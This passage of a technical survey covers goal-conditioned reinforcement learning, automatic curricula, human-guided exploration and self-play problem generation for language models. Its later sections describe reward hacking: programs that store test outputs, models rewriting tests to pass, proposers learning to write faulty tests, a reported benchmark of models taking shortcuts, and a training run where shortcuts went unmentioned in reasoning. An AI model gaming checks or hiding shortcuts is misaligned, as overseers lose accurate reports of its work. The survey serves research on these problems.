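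Very long tasks are still hard. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning could build a tower of two cubes but fell behind as the number of cubes grew. The paper's method, C-Slerp, adds intermediate targets. It places the representations on a sphere, corrects for the possibility that going from A to B is harder than going back, and then finds points along the arc between the current state and the goal. The policy heads for the farthest point that appears reachable based on its own scores.

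C-Slerp also sets the number of targets and revises it as the tower grows. Versions with a fixed number made little progress on an eight-cube tower. With no reward, demonstrations or easier practice goals, the full method learned to build that tower when it could apply forces directly to the cubes, and towers of up to five cubes when it had to use a gripper. Two established methods that reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar states never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

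### Several agents with one goal

Writing a reward function is even harder for a team, because the function has to encourage useful contributions from each member. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the team one shared goal instead. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and chooses its own actions, but all share the same networks. The encoders learn which team outcomes tend to follow from one agent's action, and each agent picks actions that make the team's goal more likely.

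The researchers tested this in five simulated battle settings based on the video game StarCraft. The goal was to reduce the enemy units' total health to zero. In four settings, only their method won any battles. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams. In a separate test against two methods designed for sparse rewards, it won 60% of battles after five million steps, while the other two won almost none.

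Early in training, the units fled to the edge of the map and died there. They later learned to stand still and shoot. By two million steps, they had tried several strategies but had not yet won. By the end, they were concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, though none of these tactics had been rewarded.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about reward design. First, the competing methods received only a reward of 1 for winning, although their original versions also rewarded damage to enemies. Second, using total enemy health as the goal variable may have helped the goal-conditioned method. A team that reduces the total from 300 to 200 has reached the goal "200", and the encoders can learn how that goal relates to the final goal of 0. A goal that only distinguished winning from losing would have no such intermediate steps. Nimonkar and colleagues report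 that their method is not overly sensitive to the choice of goal variable, but that encoding the same task differently can somewhat change learning.

In another experiment, each limb of a single simulated robot was a separate agent, and the robot's position was their shared goal. On two tasks, the limb agents learned faster than a single policy controlling the whole body, possibly because each agent had fewer joints to coordinate.

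### Goals against hand-written rewards

A fairer test of whether goals can replace reward design is to compare them with dense rewards that experts wrote for the same tasks. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive scores with PPO, one of the most widely used reward-based algorithms, and compares the result with ordinary PPO trained on each environment's dense reward. The version without rewards did as well or better on 12 of the 18 tasks.

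The result depended on whether the actions were discrete or continuous. The contrastive version matched PPO on grid worlds and StarCraft battles, where an agent chooses from a short list of actions, and beat it on Connector, a puzzle in which agents connect points on a grid. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, PPO with a dense reward did better, so engineers who train robots may still gain from writing one.

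In Connector, the contrastive method's advantage over PPO also grew as the task got harder. With three agents on a 5 × 5 grid, both methods succeeded about 91% of the time. With 23 agents on a 15 × 15 grid, the contrastive method succeeded 10.7% of the time and PPO 0.6%. Osman and colleagues suggest that errors in PPO's value estimates can build up over long episodes, because PPO passes the estimates back from one step to the next, and that successes become too rare to learn from.

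The researchers then tested how much the designer's choices matter by writing seven plausible reward functions and seven plausible goals for each of two tasks, Connector and a battle with ten units a side. The gap between the best and worst reward functions was far larger than the gap between the best and worst goals, and even rough goals worked fairly well. This is direct evidence that a goal can be easier to get right than a reward function. However, it comes from only two tasks, and the size of each gap depends on which alternatives the researchers thought of. Some of the reward functions were sparse, so part of the difference probably reflects how hard they were to learn from rather than how badly they described the task. The experiment measured how often the agents won, so it doesn't show whether a rough goal leads to unwanted behaviour along the way.

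### Physical robots and recorded data

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. A typical run in Swaminathan and colleagues' experiments took 50 or 100 million steps. At ten actions per second, a physical robot would have to run nonstop for almost four months to take 100 million steps.

Training in simulation and then moving the policy to a real robot avoids that problem. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, where it had to strike a moving puck so that the puck hit a chosen target. On the real table, the paper's method hit 12 of 20 targets, ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning hit five, and four methods that had only a sparse reward for success hit none. The two contrastive methods had almost the same success rate (50% and 48%) in the version of the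 simulator built for transfer, so most of the gap between them appeared on the real table. Twenty shots per method is too few to estimate the size of that gap reliably.

Shen and colleagues also explain why contrastive learning has trouble with objects. A puck moves by itself except when the paddle touches it. That brief contact determines where the puck goes, but later states chosen at random as positive examples usually come from well before or well after it. Any error in predicting the effect of the hit then grows as the puck travels. They address this by choosing positive examples more often from moments when the paddle is close to the puck.

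This brings back some task-specific design. Someone has to mark which parts of the state belong to the robot and which to the object, and set the distance at which contact is likely. That is much less to specify than a reward function, but a designer would otherwise put the same kind of knowledge into a shaping term for approaching the puck.

The alternative is to learn from existing recordings. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recorded data to learn a distance between states. This distance can differ by direction, since knocking a tower down can be quicker than building it. The distance from A to C also can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This allows the method to join parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. It handled tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and on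 real robots it could combine behaviours into new sequences.

*PRTS* (2026) applies contrastive learning to a general-purpose robot model that takes camera images and written instructions. The instruction serves as the goal, and the model learns from recordings without reward labels how likely each situation is to lead to what the instruction describes. On benchmarks and on two kinds of real robot, one with two arms, the model matched or outperformed the strongest earlier models of its type. Users can also state goals in words instead of giving coordinates. But the agent no longer collects its own experience, so people have to provide recordings that cover the relevant behaviour.

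### What a person still has to choose

Someone has to supply the goal and decide which part of the state it describes. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a few coordinates, such as the position of a robot or a ball, and wrote the code that reads them from the full state. For the StarCraft goal, someone had to see that a single number could express victory. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no obvious goal of this kind.

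The designer also sets the discount factor γ, which controls how far in the future the positive examples lie and how much the agent gains by reaching the goal early. As with other methods, someone has to design the observations and actions and either build a simulator or supply recordings. Tasks that involve contact may need extra information about the objects.

Goal-reaching agents can be trained without a success test, but researchers still need one to evaluate them. Nimonkar and colleagues, for example, counted a walking robot as successful when it was within half a metre of its target. A person has to choose such thresholds and decide whether the agent must stay at the goal or only touch it. Whether staying is required can change which method looks better. In one of Swaminathan and colleagues' mazes, their method reached the goal in 55% of episodes, compared with 41% for ordinary contrastive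 reinforcement learning, but spent fewer steps there on average (238 compared with 261).

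## Choosing training goals automatically

An agent that can pursue many goals needs a rule for choosing which one to attempt next. It learns little from a goal so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds, because all the attempts earn the same reward. If the arm tries a goal ten times with a 50% chance of success each time, the attempts will almost certainly include both successes and failures. With a 1% chance, all ten will fail about 90% of the time.

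Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn something from failures, but only about states it already reaches. A designer can help it reach further by arranging practice goals from easy to hard, a simple form of curriculum. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, describe hand-made curricula as tedious to design and specific to one environment. They can also require specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants an agent to make a particular molecule and would have to list several easier ones for it to practise on.

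### Goals the agent sometimes reaches

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network to propose goals that the agent reaches on some attempts but not all. Their method, Goal GAN, counts a goal as suitable if the current policy's success rate is between 0.1 and 0.9. It repeats these steps:

1. A generator network turns random numbers into new goals. These make up two thirds of the practice goals, and the rest come from a store of earlier goals so that the agent doesn't forget them.
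2. The policy trains on the practice goals with a sparse reward.
3. The program calculates the success rate for each goal and labels the goal suitable or unsuitable.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for suitable goals and −1 for both unsuitable goals and the generator's own proposals.
5. The generator learns to propose goals for which the discriminator outputs 0, halfway between the two.

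Suppose the arm is learning to push a puck, and one round includes five goals with 20 attempts at each.

| Distance to the goal | Successes | Success rate | Label |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 cm | 20 | 100% | Too easy |
| 20 cm | 16 | 80% | Suitable |
| 30 cm | 7 | 35% | Suitable |
| 40 cm | 3 | 15% | Suitable |
| 60 cm | 0 | 0% | Too hard |

In the next round, the generator mostly proposes distances between 20 and 40 cm. Random noise in its output puts a few proposals slightly outside that range, such as 45 cm. As the arm improves, its success rate at 20 cm passes 90% and that goal drops out, while 45 cm becomes suitable. The practice goals move outwards without anyone setting a schedule.

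An untrained agent fails at almost every goal, so the generator would have no suitable examples to train on. Florensa and colleagues therefore first train the generator on states that the untrained agent happens to visit.

The researchers tested Goal GAN on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. The robot learned faster with Goal GAN than with two earlier curriculum methods, and much faster than with random goals, which wasted most attempts on places it could not yet reach. When the researchers kept the random goals but penalized the robot for its distance from the goal, it learned to stand still. In a simpler maze with several branching paths, Goal GAN raised a moving point's average success rate across all goals from 1.4% to 98% in 100 rounds.

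Florensa and colleagues report that the method gives essentially the same results with any lower bound up to 0.25 and any upper bound of 0.75 or higher, so the two bounds are much easier to choose than the weights in a typical reward function. In the robot experiments, only about 20% of the practice goals had suitable difficulty, yet the agent learned almost as well as one whose goals were all suitable.

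In one test, the best policy was to travel in a straight line, and random goals with a distance reward gave perfect results without a curriculum. Goal GAN was more useful in the maze, where moving straight towards the goal often leads to a wall.

Goal GAN also assumes that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy can reach it reliably, which may not hold when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if gusts of wind make even the best policy miss a target half the time, the success rate stays near 50%, and Goal GAN will keep treating the target as good practice after the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

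### Alice sets a goal and Bob attempts it

Asymmetric self-play replaces the generator with a second agent that has to reach each goal before proposing it. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as extra practice for an agent learning one target task. *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used it as the only source of training goals for a simulated robot arm. Researchers have since applied the same division between proposer and solver to language models.

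The proposer, Alice, moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps. The simulator then restores the starting state, and the solver, Bob, has to put every object back where Alice left it, to within 4 cm and about 11 degrees. Alice gets more reward when Bob fails, so it learns to set harder goals as Bob improves. Every goal is possible because Alice has just reached it with the same kind of arm.

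Rewarding Alice only for Bob's failures would produce many useless goals, so Plappert and colleagues added rules. If Alice moves nothing, or knocks an object off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends. Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, but loses 3 if any object is outside the area that the gripper can reach and the camera can see.

| Alice's goal | Reward if Bob fails | Reward if Bob succeeds |
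|---|---:|---:|
| All objects inside the area | 6 | 1 |
| At least one object outside it | 3 | −2 |

These numbers make up a small hand-written reward function, which carries the usual risk of a loophole. Suppose Bob always fails when an object is outside the area, so Alice earns 3 for such a goal. If Bob fails a fraction p of the goals inside the area, Alice earns an average of 1 + 5p for those, which is more than 3 only if p is above 0.4. Once Bob solves more than 60% of the permitted goals, Alice would therefore expect to earn more from a single goal by putting objects outside the area. A larger penalty would prevent this, but someone has to notice the problem and choose the number.

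Bob's reward also needed some design. Bob gets 1 point for each object it puts in place and 5 more when all of them are in place, but loses the point if an object moves away again. Without that deduction, Bob could move one object in and out of place and collect the point each time.

### What self-play achieved on the table

Plappert and colleagues trained Alice and Bob with one or two blocks, then gave Bob four kinds of task that the researchers had designed separately: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking. Bob learned to do all four, though it had never trained on them specifically. An agent trained directly on a mixture of the four made no progress.

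The researchers also wrote three curricula by hand for the same mixture. One gradually increased the distance to the goal and the required rotational accuracy, and its agent learned only to push and flip a single block. Another slowly raised the share of lifting and stacking goals, and its agent learned nothing. A combination of the two didn't teach the agent to lift or stack. The team reports spending "a decent amount of time" improving these curricula, so the failures are good evidence that a curriculum can be hard to write.

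These results are weaker evidence that Alice chose better goals, because whenever Bob failed to reach a goal, it also trained to copy the actions Alice had used to reach it. Without this copying, Bob failed all the separate tasks, as the agent with no curriculum had. The hand-made curricula provided no demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of goals.

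A larger version trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes and used 256 GPUs for each of the two policies, while the block experiments used one GPU per policy. Without further training, Bob could complete many tasks with unfamiliar objects, including, in some attempts, setting a table and standing up dominoes. It had more trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces that had to fit together, and stacks of more than three blocks.

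In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) used self-play to teach an arm reusable skills, then trained a separate controller to combine them for each new task. The policies also worked on a real arm. The researchers penalised Alice, the agent that sets goals, for placing the cube outside a region 35 cm on each side. They describe hand-crafted penalties like this as a way to build in prior knowledge about which goals are desirable.

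Alice can propose only what it has learned to do, which slows early training. Du and colleagues point out that an unskilled Alice may waste many episodes on simple, repetitive goals. In their method, CuSP, two generators propose goals and two students attempt them. Each generator's reward is one student's return minus the other's. This difference is an estimate of regret, which other researchers use to generate whole environments. A generator gets no reward for a goal that neither student can reach, which discourages impossible goals. If one student forgets a goal that the other can still reach, the difference grows and a generator becomes more likely to propose that goal again. In simulated navigation, walking and object-handling tasks, CuSP's agents handled unfamiliar goals better than agents trained with Goal GAN or self-play.

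### Asking people which state is closer

People can often tell which of two situations is closer to a goal without knowing how to reach it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use such judgements to choose where a robot explores. Their method, HuGE, shows a person two states the robot has visited, along with the goal, and asks which state is closer. A network learns an estimated distance d from the answers, on the assumption that the person picks state 1 over state 2 with probability

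e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

For example, if the estimated distances are 1 and 2, the person should pick the first state 73% of the time. The robot then chooses one of its visited states as a temporary target, with probability proportional to e^(−αd), where d is the state's estimated distance and α controls how much the robot relies on the estimates. It travels to that state, acts at random for a while, and adds the episode to its memory.

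HuGE trains the policy separately from the human answers. It relabels each episode so that every later state counts as a goal, then trains the policy to copy the actions that led there. A wrong answer can therefore send the robot to an unhelpful place, but it cannot cause that place to be counted as success in the policy's training.

Suppose three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4. With α = 1, the robot picks them about 71%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. If wrong answers have swapped the first and last estimates, the robot will choose the best state only about 3.5% of the time. Exploration becomes much slower, but the robot still sometimes reaches that state and can continue from there. If the same estimates served as a reward function, the policy would be trained to reach the wrong state, and further training would make it better at doing so.

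Torne and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the answers. Training took longer, but the agent still learned to reach the goal. In a very large environment, though, exploration may be so slow that the agent effectively never finds the goal. Copying relabelled actions can also teach the agent to repeat lucky runs when outcomes depend on chance, as can happen with HER.

### Four hours of answers from 109 people

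The largest test with real people used a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The researchers recruited 109 acquaintances in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers. Participants took less than two minutes each on average, or under four hours in total. The robot learned the task faster from their answers than from answers generated by a formula. It also did better with their answers than with 1,670 answers from four people, although that comparison changes both the number of people and the number of answers.

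In their main comparison of HuGE with other methods, Torne and colleagues used a formula instead of people to judge which of two states was closer to the goal. For each of the six simulated tasks, the formula was a simple distance-based score. HuGE eventually performed as well as a version that always explored from the best available state. But when they gave the same formula to the reward-based algorithm PPO as a dense reward, PPO performed very badly on most of the tasks. A formula that is too crude to use as a reward can therefore still be good enough to guide exploration.

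The researchers also trained a physical robot arm directly from camera images. It learned a pick-and-place task with about 130 answers over 20 to 30 hours, and learned to draw the letter U with 150 answers over six hours. Both runs started from five imperfect demonstrations, because learning without them would have taken too long. Someone also had to build a way to reset the scene between attempts, by pulling the objects back into the corners or wiping the drawing board. Because there was no formula for a good drawing, two people rated the results from 0 to 10.

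HuGE thus replaces a reward function with a few hours of people answering easy questions, at least for tasks where progress is visible. A person looking at two pictures of a kitchen can see which doors are open, but two half-finished states of a puzzle may be much harder to compare, since the one that looks closer to the solution can be a dead end.

### Using the agent's own estimates

Several newer methods get this guidance from networks that the agent has to train anyway. *Unsupervised Contrastive Goal Reaching* (2025) builds on contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent uses its learned scores to judge which goals are within reach and proposes practice goals without a separate generator. This method outperformed strong earlier ones on a variety of tasks, especially when goals were complex and high-dimensional.

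Some methods for choosing goals have to model the whole range of possibilities. GoalKDE, from *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), for example, continually estimates how densely the agent's visited states cover each part of the state space. This is manageable when a goal is a position on a floor, but much harder when it is a camera image.

Practice on any reachable goal can still be inefficient if the user wants only one. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose practice goals that also lie in the direction of the target. From the states the agent has already reached, their method picks the goal g with the highest value of

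α[V(s₀,g) + σ(s₀,g)] + (1 − α)[V(g,g*) + σ(g,g*)]

Here s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target. V is the negative of the estimated number of steps between two states, and σ measures how much V varies across several copies of the value network. Adding σ favours goals that the agent hasn't yet mastered.

With α = 0.5, a state 40 steps from the start and 50 from the target, with uncertainties of 10 and 15, scores 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × (−35) = −32.5. A state just as far from the start but 120 steps from the target, with the same uncertainties, scores −67.5. An easy state 10 steps from the start and 90 from the target, with uncertainties of 1 and 5, scores −47. The agent practises on the first state because it is fairly hard and lies in a useful direction.

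The method adjusts α during training to keep the success rate on practice goals near a set level, and a level of about 50% worked best. Under simplifying assumptions, Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to reach the target grows in proportion to its distance and doesn't depend on the size of the goal space. In simulated movement and object-handling tasks, their agents reached targets that earlier exploration methods could not.

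### Practice for tasks nobody has named yet

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the agent will later have to do. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) presents ULEE, which trains an agent on goals of its own so that it can later work out an unfamiliar task over several attempts. The policy uses its memory of earlier observations, actions and rewards to improve from one attempt to the next, and doesn't take a goal as input.

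ULEE therefore measures difficulty by the agent's success rate on later attempts only. Suppose the agent gets 30 attempts at a goal, fails the first 20 and succeeds in eight of the last ten. Goal GAN's rule would reject the goal as too hard, because the success rate on the first attempt is 0. ULEE would keep it, because the success rate over the last ten attempts is 0.8. Both methods keep goals with success rates between 0.1 and 0.9. Measuring difficulty this way requires many attempts, so ULEE trains a network to predict it and a second agent to search for states with high predicted difficulty.

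In small simulated grid worlds with objects and hidden rules, the trained agent reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals in 20 episodes as either random behaviour or an established method for learning skills without rewards. However, it could not solve the hardest tasks, and on two of the three benchmarks it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after time to adapt.

The results also depended heavily on how goals were defined during practice. One version defined a goal by how many objects of each type were on the grid, and another by the agent's position and the exact layout. On a later task that required unlocking a door, agents trained with object counts scored 0.75 on average and those trained with exact layouts scored 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only had to walk to a square, the object-count agents scored 0.23 and the layout agents 0.53, though these scores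 varied a lot between runs. A likely reason is that unlocking a door changes the objects on the grid and walking doesn't. Even when an agent chooses its own goals, the way a person defined those goals can lead it to practise the wrong things.

ULEE doesn't remove the need for a reward on the final task either. To find out what the user wants, the agent needs some reward during its attempts, so someone still has to provide at least a success test for each new task.

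### When a curriculum is worth the cost

Liu and colleagues' agent did better by always aiming at the final goal than by practising on a range of goals that people had chosen, which counts against these methods. It also outperformed RIS, a method that automatically picks subgoals halfway to the target. RIS made progress only on the simplest task, the spiral maze. Practising on a range of goals didn't make the agent more adaptable either. When the researchers moved the object slightly before or during an attempt, the agent trained on the single goal did better in three of four comparisons.

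But the finding depends on the learning algorithm, since the reward-based ones that Liu and colleagues tried rarely succeeded when aiming only at the final goal. For those algorithms, nothing else in the training replaces practice goals. Even contrastive learning can fail without them, as it did in some of Swaminathan and colleagues' training runs.

Florensa and colleagues wanted an agent that could reach every point in a maze, rather than just one distant point. Pappalardo had no final goal to give the agent. In both cases, an automatic method saves a person from choosing the practice goals.

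These methods also require extra experience. Alice needs about as many attempts as Bob, and ULEE's search for goals adds 25% more training steps. For a single known goal, it therefore makes sense to try contrastive learning on that goal first, since this takes almost no setup, and to add a curriculum if some runs never reach the goal. A designer who uses a reward-based algorithm, or who wants an agent that can reach many goals, has more reason to start with a curriculum.

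### Choices left to the designer

Automatic curricula choose goals from a space that a person has defined. For a four-legged robot, Florensa and colleagues reduced a 41-number state to two coordinates, set the limits of the area goals could come from, and counted an attempt as successful if the robot came within 0.5 units of the goal. The designer also sets difficulty bounds or a target success rate, though these seem to need little tuning.

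Someone has to rule out goals that would be useless or harmful to practise. Plappert and colleagues did this with validity rules and penalties for Alice, so they had to anticipate what could go wrong. HuGE needs people to answer questions during training, and it also needed demonstrations for a physical robot.

Training usually requires a simulator and a way to reset the environment. Resetting is particularly demanding in self-play because Bob must start from exactly the same state as Alice, which is easy in simulation but difficult with real objects on a table. Someone still has to build the simulator and choose the objects and starting positions the agents use to make goals.

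## Tasks and answer checkers for training language models

Much of today's reinforcement learning trains language models on problems whose answers a program or judge can check. The problem serves as the goal, and the checker serves as the success test. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The same reward rule therefore covers every task, as it does for a goal-conditioned policy, and people put their effort into writing problems and building checkers.

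Suppose a model writes eight answers to an algebra problem and three are right, for an average reward of 0.375. GRPO, which Xu and colleagues also used as a baseline for robots, compares each answer's reward with that average. Before a rescaling step, each right answer counts for +0.625 and each wrong one for −0.375. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every difference is 0 and the rewards give no training signal. Problems, like practice goals, therefore have to suit the model's current ability, and a collection that works now will become too easy as the model improves.

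### Unit tests, proof checkers and rubrics

The usual checker for code is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the correct one. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sorting function tested on an empty list, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program that stores the three expected outputs passes every test but can't sort any other list. If the model can edit the files it works with, it may also be able to replace the tests with ones that always pass.

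A formal verifier would reject the program with stored outputs. The task is given as a specification, which states mathematically what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The model writes a program and a proof, and the verifier accepts them only if the program meets the specification for every allowed input. But the specification can be wrong. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

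Tests and proofs cannot check an essay or a piece of advice. Developers can instead use another language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 examples chosen to expose a bias toward answers with a certain length, formatting or tone. The judges preferred the right answer 36% to 54% of the time without a rubric and 64% to 84% of the time with one. Even the best judge was wrong in about one case in six, and training a model on its scores would reinforce whatever in the answers misled it.

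Some current models exploit such weaknesses far more often than others. According to a French-language news report, *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, the AI security company Gray Swan measured how often 20 models took a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Developers can also apply a sensible penalty in the wrong place. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

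### Where the problems come from

According to *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), training used to need questions with labelled answers. Newer methods can score answers without an answer key, for example by treating the model's most common answer as correct, but people still have to curate good questions. The paper calls this work labour-intensive and hard to automate at scale, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement.

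Suitable problems can be scarce in formally verified programming. Wilf and colleagues used three collections of problems for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The largest had 274 problems and came from a pipeline that translated verified programs from another language. The second had 85 and came from an open-source project that translated Python exercises into Verus. The smallest had 78 and was adapted from an existing set of programming exercises. People wrote the original problems, and each had to be restated precisely enough for a verifier to check.

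### A model that writes its own problems

Proposer-solver self-play is meant to remove the need for people to write the problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and both learn from the results. This method comes from the robot experiments with Alice and Bob. Alice could propose only tasks it had just done, but a language model can propose a problem it has never solved or one that has no solution.

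Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this difficulty by using Python tasks, because running the code shows whether an answer is right. One model both sets and solves the tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which the solver has to supply. If the program doubles every number in a list and sorts the result, the solver might be given the program and the input 3, 1 and have to predict the output 2, 6. It might instead have to find an input that gives 2, 6, or write a program that turns one list into the other.

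The proposer needs a reward of its own. One natural choice favours problems that the solver gets right about half the time:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Here p is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *CompassPlay*, a 2026 paper discussed below, gives Absolute Zero's rule as 1 − p for problems the solver solves sometimes but not always. The two rules have quite different effects.

| Solve rate p | 1 − 2\|p − 0.5\| | 1 − p |
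|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first rule treats problems the solver nearly always gets right and problems it nearly always gets wrong as equally poor practice. The second pushes the proposer towards the hardest problems the solver can still occasionally solve.

Chen and colleagues' system starts with only a prompt that names a topic. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver receives a reward of 1 for each answer that agrees with the majority of its attempts and 0 for the others. The proposer, which writes the problems, receives 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise. For programming, the proposer also writes five unit tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its code passes.

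Small Qwen2.5 models, open models from Alibaba, improved in accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. A control that rewarded only the format of answers reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. Learning the format might therefore account for about 11 of the 16 points gained on equations, but only 3.5 of the 15.7 points gained on multiplication.

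Majority voting also has a weakness, because training reinforces any mistake the model makes in most of its attempts. Yu and colleagues found that gains faded in a related method that uses the model's own answers as training labels. A 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered it. The researchers suggest that errors in the labels had accumulated.

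### Problems that only look difficult

Hard problems and badly written ones can have the same solve rate. Suppose the proposer poses the problem 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2) and records 16 as the answer. Some people read the expression as (8 ÷ 2) × 4, which is 16, and others as 8 ÷ (2 × 4), which is 1. If the solver's attempts split evenly between the two answers, p is 0.5 and the proposer gets the full reward of 1, even though the solver learns only which reading the proposer chose.

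If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the proposer earns nothing under this rule for a task that nobody can complete, because p is 0. With partial credit, it can earn a reward for such a task. For example, if a task asks for a timetable that meets two conditions and the second is impossible, every attempt that meets the first could score 0.5, and the proposer would again earn 1.

Chen and colleagues' rule for programming has a similar loophole. The proposer earns 1 when a program passes some but not all of the tests. If the solver writes a correct program and all five tests are correct, the program passes them all and the proposer earns 0. If one test has the wrong expected output, the same program passes only four and the proposer earns 1. With a competent solver, the proposer therefore earns more from a faulty test than from a sound one. Because training strengthens whatever happened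 to earn a reward, the proposer can learn to write faulty tests without understanding why they are rewarded.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proposer trained only to produce tasks of medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable ones. In its experiments on logic puzzles, self-play without guidance produced no valid puzzles.

### Checking the problem first

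Huang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the proposer's reward by 1 if the task passes a quality check and by 0 if it doesn't. To pass, the task must have the right format and satisfy validators written for that type of task. The solver's attempts must also produce a single most common answer that matches the one the proposer recorded.

The last condition rejects the ambiguous sum if four of eight attempts give 16 and four give 1, because neither answer is the most common. But if five attempts give 16, the task passes with a solve rate of 0.625 and earns 0.75, so a validator would have to detect the ambiguity. The condition also rejects sound problems that the solver usually gets wrong in the same way, which may be the most useful ones for training it. If the proposer and most of the solver's attempts make the same mistake, their wrong answers will agree and the problem will pass.

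The validators come in packages called skills. Each skill also contains rules, hints and examples for writing one kind of task. An automatic controller revises skills that produce invalid tasks, removes obsolete skills and adds new ones. The method raised scores by up to 42.9 percentage points on software tool use and up to 12.0 on logical reasoning, and it consistently outperformed self-play without skills.

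Formal verification deals with wrong answers more thoroughly. In Wilf and colleagues' method, PSV, the proposer writes a specification and the solver must write a program that provably meets it. The researchers also don't train the proposer on a reward, which removes its incentive to exploit the difficulty score. Instead, they show it earlier problems, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's results, and ask for a new one at a chosen level.

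The Verus verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct one. PSV therefore trains the solver only on accepted programs and doesn't penalise it for rejected ones. After self-play that began with the 274 translated problems, the solver's single-attempt success rate was 25.3% on one of the other collections and 16.2% on the other. A solver trained only on the original problems scored 11.0% on both, so the generated problems improved the solver's performance.

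PSV also filters out specifications that are not mathematically valid. A valid specification can still describe a worthless program, such as the sorting function that returns an empty list. This does little harm if the aim is to practise writing proofs, but it would matter if someone wanted to use the program.

### Rewarding problems for their usefulness

Two valid problems with the same solve rate can differ greatly in how much a model learns from them. A model may be right half the time when it predicts the output of a program that multiplies several long numbers, but practising such predictions may do little for its programming. An alternative to using solve rate is to reward the proposer according to how much a problem helps the solver improve.

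SOAR, a 2026 method, measures this directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated problems, tests the copy on a separate set of reference problems and uses the gain in accuracy as the proposer's reward. This takes a lot of computing. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that 20 training steps took 109 GPU-hours with its own version of SOAR, while 200 steps of its new method took an average of 95 GPU-hours.

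CompassPlay estimates usefulness without training a copy. Training on a problem changes the solver's weights in a particular direction. The method calculates this direction for the new problem and for the reference problems, and the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A positive value means a small step of training on the new problem should also reduce the solver's errors on the reference problems.

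The researchers compared this reward with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same kinds of coding task. They also trained a version in which only the solver's results counted. The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver's reward only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
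| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
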